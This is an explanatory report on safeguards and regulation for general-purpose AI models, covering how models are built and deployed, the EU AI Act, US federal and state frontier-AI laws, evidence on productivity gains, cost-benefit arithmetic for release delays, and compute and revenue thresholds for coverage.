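# Safeguards for general-purpose AI models that converse and write code

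## How these models work and where a rule can apply

A general-purpose AI model is software that a company trains on very large amounts of data and that can do many different tasks, such as explaining a tax form, holding a long conversation, translating a letter, or writing and running a program. Some of the best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. A safeguard here means any measure to prevent or limit harm from a model, whether its maker builds it in, someone places it around the model, or a legislature imposes it on the company. Governments and companies disagree about which safeguards the law should require.

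The European Union's 2024 AI Act (quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

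### From training data to a product

The developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider", is the company that trains a model and makes it available. It first collects and cleans text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and then pre-trains the model on this data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model consists of layers of simple connected computing units, and that the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistake, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

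Pre-training produces a base model with broad information but no particular way of behaving. Developers then refine it in post-training, where they may train it on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, or, for mathematics and code, reward answers that a computer can check. Post-training also teaches a model to decline certain requests. Because the abilities and the refusals are both stored in the weights, an engineer cannot remove a model's knowledge of explosives by deleting a line of code. A law can require a test of a model's behaviour much more easily than it can prescribe the model's contents.

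A model needs other parts before a customer can use it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the law, treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. GPT-5, for example, was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent combines the same kind of model with tools, such as a browser, a memory or access to a computer's files, and with software that lets it plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in early 2026.

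Most products come from firms other than the model's developer. A deployer is a company that uses someone else's model in a product or in its own work. It usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which its software sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 4 million programmers had built something with the company's technology (Dataconomy, *ChatGPT reaches 800M weekly active users*, 2025).

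Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

### One request, from the user to the developer and back

Suppose a furniture shop's website has a support assistant that runs on a developer's model through an API. The shop is the deployer, and the assistant can issue refunds itself. A customer writes that a table arrived broken and asks for a refund.

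A rule can apply as early as training, months before the customer writes. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against later harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Governments can also ask developers for information at this stage. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The difficulty with rules at this stage is that nobody yet knows what people will do with the model.

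A rule can next apply at release. The AI Act's duties for developers begin when a model goes on the EU market, and under Recital 97 a model counts as on the market even if the developer sells only its own product built on it. The duties do not apply to purely internal use, provided that it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. At release, a law can require tests, documents for deployers, or a delay. The developer also decides then whether to publish the weights, a decision it cannot reverse once the weights are out.

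The shop has opened an account to use the API, so the developer can find out who its customer is, and a law can require it to check. That check would reach only the shop. The person with the broken table has no account with the developer, which sees traffic from a furniture business. Executive Order 14110 addressed the layer below, the rented computers on which people train models. It called for regulations requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to record a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses.

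The customer's message goes first to the shop's server. The shop adds its own instructions, such as a limit on refunds, and sends the whole text to the company that runs the model. Either company can screen the request before the model processes it, but the shop can be far stricter because it knows what its assistant is for. For example, it can block questions about nerve agents, which a shop's assistant has no need to answer. The model's answer returns by the same route. The model may decline the request, a separate filter may block the answer, and the shop may have to tell the customer that a machine wrote it.

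If the assistant pays out the refund itself, money can move without a person first reading its output and acting on it. A deployer can cap the sums, confine the agent to a few systems (called sandboxing) or have an employee approve each payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons for caution about employee approval. Decisions are often too fast and too numerous for people to review, and people tend to trust a system's output more than they should.

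After a failure, the shop and the developer can use the logs to trace what went wrong, and a law can require them to report it, compensate the customer or pay a fine. The developer of a closed model can also correct the fault for every deployer at once.

Much of this no longer applies if the shop runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer then has no account to check, no request to screen and no log to read. The law can still be enforced against the shop, but perhaps not against an anonymous person who downloads the same model, who can also train it further to remove its refusals. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which stops casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. So a rule for developers of open-weight models has to apply almost entirely to what they do before they release the weights.

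### Misuse, unreliable output and harmful content

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to help them do wrong, such as committing fraud, breaking into a computer system or making a weapon. The strength of the evidence varies by type of misuse. Scams and fake intimate images are well documented, though there are no good figures on how common they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in cyberattacks, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. There is less evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons.

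Unreliable output can cause harm without bad intent, as when a model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives poor advice, and someone relies on it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions court cases in the United States and South Africa in which lawyers filed documents citing judgments that a model had made up. Agents increase the risk because their mistakes can take effect before a person notices. The most extreme risk in this group is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

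Harmful content is text or images that do damage in themselves, such as a sexual picture of a real person who never consented, or a conversation that draws a lonely user further away from other people. Companion apps, whose chatbots maintain a relationship with the user, have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show more loneliness and less social contact, although that pattern alone does not establish whether the app is the cause. States differ widely on what else counts as harmful content, especially in politics.

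The groups overlap (a fake nude is both misuse and harmful content), but they call for safeguards at different points. Knowing who holds an account helps against fraud but doesn't stop a model from inventing a court case. Researchers often add a further group, including job losses and the concentration of economic power in a few firms, which developers can do little to affect through the design of a model.

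### Why rules for a single purpose fail

Most product law starts from a product's purpose. The European Commission took that approach when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that lobbied on the law, recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the proposal would have placed strict duties on a system for screening job applicants but not on a spam filter. A general-purpose model can do both tasks and thousands of others. Gstrein and colleagues point out that such a model by definition has no specific purpose by which to assign it to a risk category.

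Even on a narrow subject, the text of a request may not show whether it is legitimate. Two people might ask a model how the same flaw in a hospital's file server works and what code would demonstrate it. The hospital has hired one of them to test its defences, and the other wants to steal patient records. Their requests can match word for word, and so can the correct answers. The tester has the hospital's permission, but that appears nowhere in the text, and the intruder can claim to have it too. A law that allows the answer therefore helps both of them, and one that forbids it prevents the tester from doing the job.

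Executive Order 14110 treated AI that finds software vulnerabilities as both a danger and a useful tool. Its definition of a dangerous model covered models that enable powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". It also ordered the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try using AI, including language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software.

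Purpose-based rules still work for deployers. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients knows what the model is for and can be held responsible for that use. A developer mostly does not know how a model will be used when it trains and releases it, and the legislative history of 2021 to 2025 is largely a dispute over what to require of developers despite this.

### History to the end of 2025

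OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Slovenia and then France, while chairing the Council of member states, had raised the question of general-purpose systems before the launch. The Council adopted a position with duties for developers of these systems on December 6, 2022, according to European Sources Online, and could not have drafted it in the six days after the launch. These dates largely support Uuk, who disputes the common account that ChatGPT caught European lawmakers unprepared, although his own institute was among those that had warned of the gap in the draft law in August 2021. ChatGPT did make the subject urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for a separate set of tiered duties, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed points in the final talks, which ended that December after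 a 36-hour session. The resulting law requires developers to provide documentation and have a copyright policy, with exemptions for some open-source releases. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, report incidents and keep them secure. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

The United States began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have models tested internally and externally before release and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, made reporting on some of these measures mandatory but gave the government no power to block a release.

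California's legislature went further with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, and developers could have faced liability for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it burdened even basic functions of a large system regardless of where it was used. The first objection is fair and applies to any threshold based on size. The second is harder to address because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot say in advance where people will use it, a problem the EU had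 just spent two years on. Newsom did not reject regulation altogether, and wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not.

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Another attempt at a ban failed in November (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025).

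On December 11, Trump signed another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones, but did not itself override any state law. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money, and directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave alone states' lawful protections for children, their rules on data centres and their own purchases of AI.

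## What the models are worth and what restrictions cost

When a rule delays or blocks a model, people lose at least what they would have gained from using it. That gain is easiest to measure in programming, because software tools record much of what programmers produce. Even there, published results range from programmers taking 55% less time to taking 19% more, depending largely on the task and the generation of the tool.

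### Programmers

GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, produced the 55% figure. In a single two-hour exercise, its researchers timed 95 developers as they built a small web server in JavaScript. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the figure became the most-repeated productivity number in the material it collected. The result is a poor guide to ordinary work because the task required no knowledge of an existing product and the model's training data probably contained many similar servers.

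Randomised trials inside companies come closer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three of them, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggests code as they type, and withheld it from the rest for seven and four months respectively. The third company gave it to everyone, but some teams got it up to six weeks before others, according to MIT Sloan. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most.

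The slowdown comes from a smaller trial with a stricter design, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, nobody could look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains, although 16 people who know a large codebase well are not typical programmers.

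The tools in that trial date from early 2025, and the same research group, METR, has struggled to measure newer ones. When METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers, AI cut the time per task by 18% for those returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it, so the experiment missed tasks on which it would have found a large gain.

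In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier estimates had differed from measured results.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programming productivity published up to 2025. It expressed results in standard deviations so that studies with different measures could be combined. The average gain was a moderate 0.33. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the company and open-source results could not be distinguished from zero. Only three of the studies took place in companies, so this is weak evidence that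 assistants fail there, but it is better evidence that laboratory figures exaggerate the gains. Studies are also hard to compare because they measure productivity in many ways. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and a single study typically uses five.

Research from 2026 on coding agents finds larger effects, but mostly without random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used data from tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where the agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI came into wide use in January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team accepts into its product, and compared early adopters with a forecast based on colleagues who used neither agent. Adopters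 merged 24% more (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted through the four months of data. The engineers already had an older version of Copilot, so the figure measures only what the agents added. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, and those who did may have been about to get busier anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no difference at that date, which is some reassurance. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

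AI coding tools increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of tool, up to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more commits (saved changes to code) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In the four app marketplaces the study also examined, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review, combine and launch what the agents write, and the slowest step limits the output. The study is observational and leaves out software that companies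 write for internal use. Still, an estimate of what the public would lose from delaying a coding model should start nearer to 30% than to 180%.

### Office work and the wider economy

The best evidence outside programming comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised online experiment with 1,174 adults. AI improved everyone's performance on a business problem and helped people with less education most. Differences in education still affected how well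 people did without AI.

General office work has shown smaller changes. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. Access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, or 3.6 hours for people who used the tool regularly, and had no clear effect on time in meetings. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, could not measure how much work got done. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences for the same product. Staff reported small time savings on most tasks and extra time on a few, such as scheduling, and the evaluators found no evidence that the department had become more productive. About 70% of the participants were volunteers, only 32% returned their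 usage diary, and they estimated the time savings themselves, so the pilot is weak evidence for or against a productivity gain.

Gains look smaller still across whole firms and countries. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of Danish employment records, which found that AI users saved 3% of their time on average and that 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached their pay. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to People Matters, 89% of them had seen no measurable effect on labour productivity in three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) did find gains in a US survey of nearly 750 executives, though the same group notes in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that measured gains lag behind those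 executives perceive.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity across the US economy differ widely. Fortune cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report that productivity had grown 1.9% more than expected since late 2022, and a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu of a 0.5% gain over ten years. AI may not have caused the extra growth in the first figure, and the second was made before capable agents existed. Official statistics also miss benefits outside paid work. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers who examined the browsing of 200,000 US households found that AI made online chores such as job hunting and travel planning 76% to 176% more efficient.

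### Science

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed it. In October OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and it withdrew three preprints over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*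 (2026).

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote those manuscripts, so a rule that only delayed public release would not have delayed them. Scientists who rely on public access would lose more from such a rule. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. They report that it got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. They had chosen well-defined problems, though, and much of a physicist's work is finding such problems.

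*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. By Microsoft's account, the system diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. Microsoft tested its own product and involved no real patients, so the health gain from using it in a hospital remains unknown. But with a lead that large, a long delay could lead to preventable deaths, and a fair account of a restriction has to include them.

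### The cost of rules

Researchers have studied the benefits of the models much more carefully than the burdens of rules. Rules take up staff time and add paperwork for companies, and users may get a model later or have a legitimate request refused (a false block).

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, put the total at €31 billion over five years in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had helped prepare the Commission's figures, objected that the Center had included the cost of quality-management systems that many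 firms already had. The Commission's low figure also deserves some suspicion, because the Commission was promoting its own bill. Neither estimate covers the duties added later for developers of general-purpose models.

Paperwork is probably a minor expense for the largest developers. Twenty compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is 2% of a $300 million development budget but could bankrupt a start-up.

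Some AI products have launched late in Europe, but the reasons are hard to establish. Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch and after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features in the EU, citing competition law, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. All three delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they are weak evidence about the burden of safety testing. The companies also chose to delay, and they had a reason to blame laws they wanted changed.

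In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks, which created something closer to an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of GitHub users in Italy with that of users elsewhere in Europe. In the short term, losing the chatbot made experienced users less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced users produced more and better code. The second result conflicts with the company trials, in which beginners gained most from AI. A few weeks of data on an early chatbot are too little to settle the matter, but they show that the loss from a block can't be assumed to equal the gain measured in a laboratory trial.

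Policymakers and developers in Washington mostly debate AI restrictions without citing numbers. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that at a September 2026 conference Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress must consider small businesses and called it "extremely naive" to expect China to follow American limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that clear rules are good for business. Neither gave an estimate in White's account. Both have interests to defend, since a large developer can meet requirements that would burden a smaller competitor.

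### Marginal risk and the timing of evidence

A restriction on a model prevents only harm that would not have happened without the model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and information. A burglar who asks a model how a common door lock works could find the same explanation in a library, so the answer adds almost no risk. A model that helps a novice correct one failed laboratory step after another may add a great deal of risk, even if every fact it uses is in a published paper. Researchers can test for marginal risk much as they test productivity, by giving one group the model and another only a search engine.

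How much risk a release seems to add depends on what counts as already available. If a regulator compares each release with every model on the market, a slightly better model adds little. But ten releases that each raise the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points together raise it by about one point, though no single release stands out. If the regulator instead compares releases with a world without AI, it may block a model when anyone can already download an equally capable one, which prevents nothing. A regulator can avoid the first error by comparing every release with what was available in a fixed year, and the second by separately assessing what the restriction would change.

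Even a good test takes time, and this creates what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may guard against a harm that was never going to occur, or require a safeguard that does not work. If it waits for proof, the harm may occur first, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. METR's trials show how quickly evidence can become outdated. They measured everyday work, and within a year developers had changed their habits so much that the method stopped working. Rare catastrophes are even harder to study, because no one can run a comparable trial of them.

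American politicians have drawn opposite conclusions. White reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to pause the most advanced development now and set up a federal agency. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls warnings of human extinction a "hoax" and points out that existing rules already hold companies responsible for harmful tools. His argument about existing rules works better for harms that a company can pay for afterwards than for those that would exceed everything it owns. Measures that mainly produce information, such as tests and incident reports, fall between these positions. They are less burdensome than a pause and shorten the wait for evidence.

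### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a law delays each new model by 30 days so that a government can test it, and that one such model would add $50 billion a year to the economy. Delaying that model costs $50 billion × 30/365, or about $4.1 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the harm it might prevent, in dollars, multiplied by the reduction in that harm's probability, exceeds $4.1 billion.

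For a harm of $1 trillion, the delay is worth its cost if it cuts the probability of the harm by 0.41 percentage points. (At $10 million per life, close to the values US agencies use, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths.) For a single harm of $1 billion, the delay costs more than it saves even if it is certain to prevent the harm. The table gives the break-even points, first assuming that the 30 days of gains are lost, and then assuming that one year's gains arrive 30 days late, at 5% annual interest.

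| Harm that the delay might prevent | Cut in probability needed if the gains are lost | Cut needed if the gains are only postponed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.41 percentage points | 0.02 points |
| $100 billion | 4.1 points | 0.2 points |
| $10 billion | 41 points | 2.1 points |
| $1 billion | impossible | 21 points |

Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the assumed worst case. US frontier laws and bills commonly define a catastrophe as mass casualties or at least about $1 billion in damage. People who agree about everything else will find the delay wasteful if they picture an event just above that line and worthwhile if they picture a pandemic. Every figure in the table is also proportional to the assumed $50 billion value of one model over its predecessor, so halving that value would halve them all. The assumption is generous, since Acemoglu's 0.5%, in an American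 economy of about $30 trillion, would be worth $150 billion a year from all AI together.

The right-hand column reflects a common objection, that a delay mostly postpones gains rather than destroying them. This is true if the model stays useful for just as long after a later release. If its successor still arrives on the original date, the 30 days of use are lost. A sick person who needed the model during those days also loses something that a later release can't restore.

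A total in dollars also does not show who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers receive most of the gains, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it will tend to accept risks that look bad for the public as a whole. One may also doubt that people should bear a risk they never agreed to merely because others gain more than they lose.

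The most serious weakness is that the probabilities are guesses. An official who thinks testing cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar harm by 0.6 percentage points should support the delay, and one who thinks 0.2 should oppose it (if the gains are lost), but there is no record of past disasters to show which of them is right. Testing also cannot remove more risk than the model poses, so if a model has a 0.1% chance of causing such a harm, even perfect testing falls short of the 0.41 points. A delay reduces risk only if testers find a danger that the developer missed and someone is able to fix it or stop the release.

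## Which models and companies the rules cover

A law that requires safeguards from developers must define which developers it covers. The definition has to be broad enough to include dangerous models without making a university group pay to assess a harmless one. Legislators have defined coverage by the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, what the model can do in tests, and the kind of product. American laws on the most capable models mostly combine computation with revenue or spending, while the EU uses computation and lets officials correct the result based on a model's capabilities.

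### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP.

The EU sets two thresholds, the first of which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters (also called weights) trained on a large amount of data. The figure is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.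 A model trained with less computation than the threshold is still general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The second line, 10^25 operations, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this line has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The model's developer has further duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. A developer can know this before training starts, because it has to reserve the computers in advance.

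Three American state laws set the figure ten times higher. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broad, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figure. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the number to Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

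### A worked calculation

For many language models, the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. ("Active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only those add to the computation.) The result is

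6 × (400 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^25

This amount of training compute is about seven times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the American one. The developer would have to assess systemic risks in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California. A model of this size reaches the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 42 trillion.

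A developer can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them would take about 84 days to train this model. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure here could be between 5.0 and 9.4 × 10^25. An error of that size doesn't change which rules cover this model, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 could be above or below the American threshold.

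Both the EU and the American states count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The EU also counts the computation a developer spends generating private training data, including data it discards. The EU excludes safety tests and research experiments that served only to inform staff.

### Revenue and spending

The state laws place the heaviest duties on developers above a revenue threshold. In California, a frontier model developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. It must publish a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements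 about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold.

New York's 2025 law originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and exempted universities doing academic research, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford an auditor, but a poor measure of whether its model is dangerous. The spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing once it had spent $100 million on training. The revenue test would not cover it until the year after its sales pass $500 million, by which time it may have trained several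 frontier models.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, classifies developers by training compute, revenue and spending. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion. These amounts cover the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to enter either of the higher tiers, so a laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

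### Ability and kind of product

The most direct way to find dangerous models is to test what they can do. The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order does this for a voluntary federal scheme, using a classified benchmark of cyber ability. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models for the test and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the agency. But developers also can't work out whether the scheme covers their models, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

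The EU considers a model's abilities as well as its training compute when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks such abilities. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards to make this argument. The Commission considers that a model that could help with a cyberattack poses systemic risk even if a filter blocks the answer.

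A law can also set its scope by type of product instead of by computation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill by Representative Daniel Didech, would apply to large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. Laws on companion chatbots are similarly based on the product. This approach suits harms that arise in conversation, because a small model can harm a lonely teenager about as easily as a large one. It would be a bad way to identify a model that can help design a weapon, since the same model may be used in a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine.

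### One company under each set of rules

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $700 million on AI development over the past three years. It has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it sells access in the EU and throughout the United States.

| Rules | How the company compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 20 times the 10^25 line; revenue is irrelevant | Presumed systemic risk |
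| California, New York and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 operations and above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developer |
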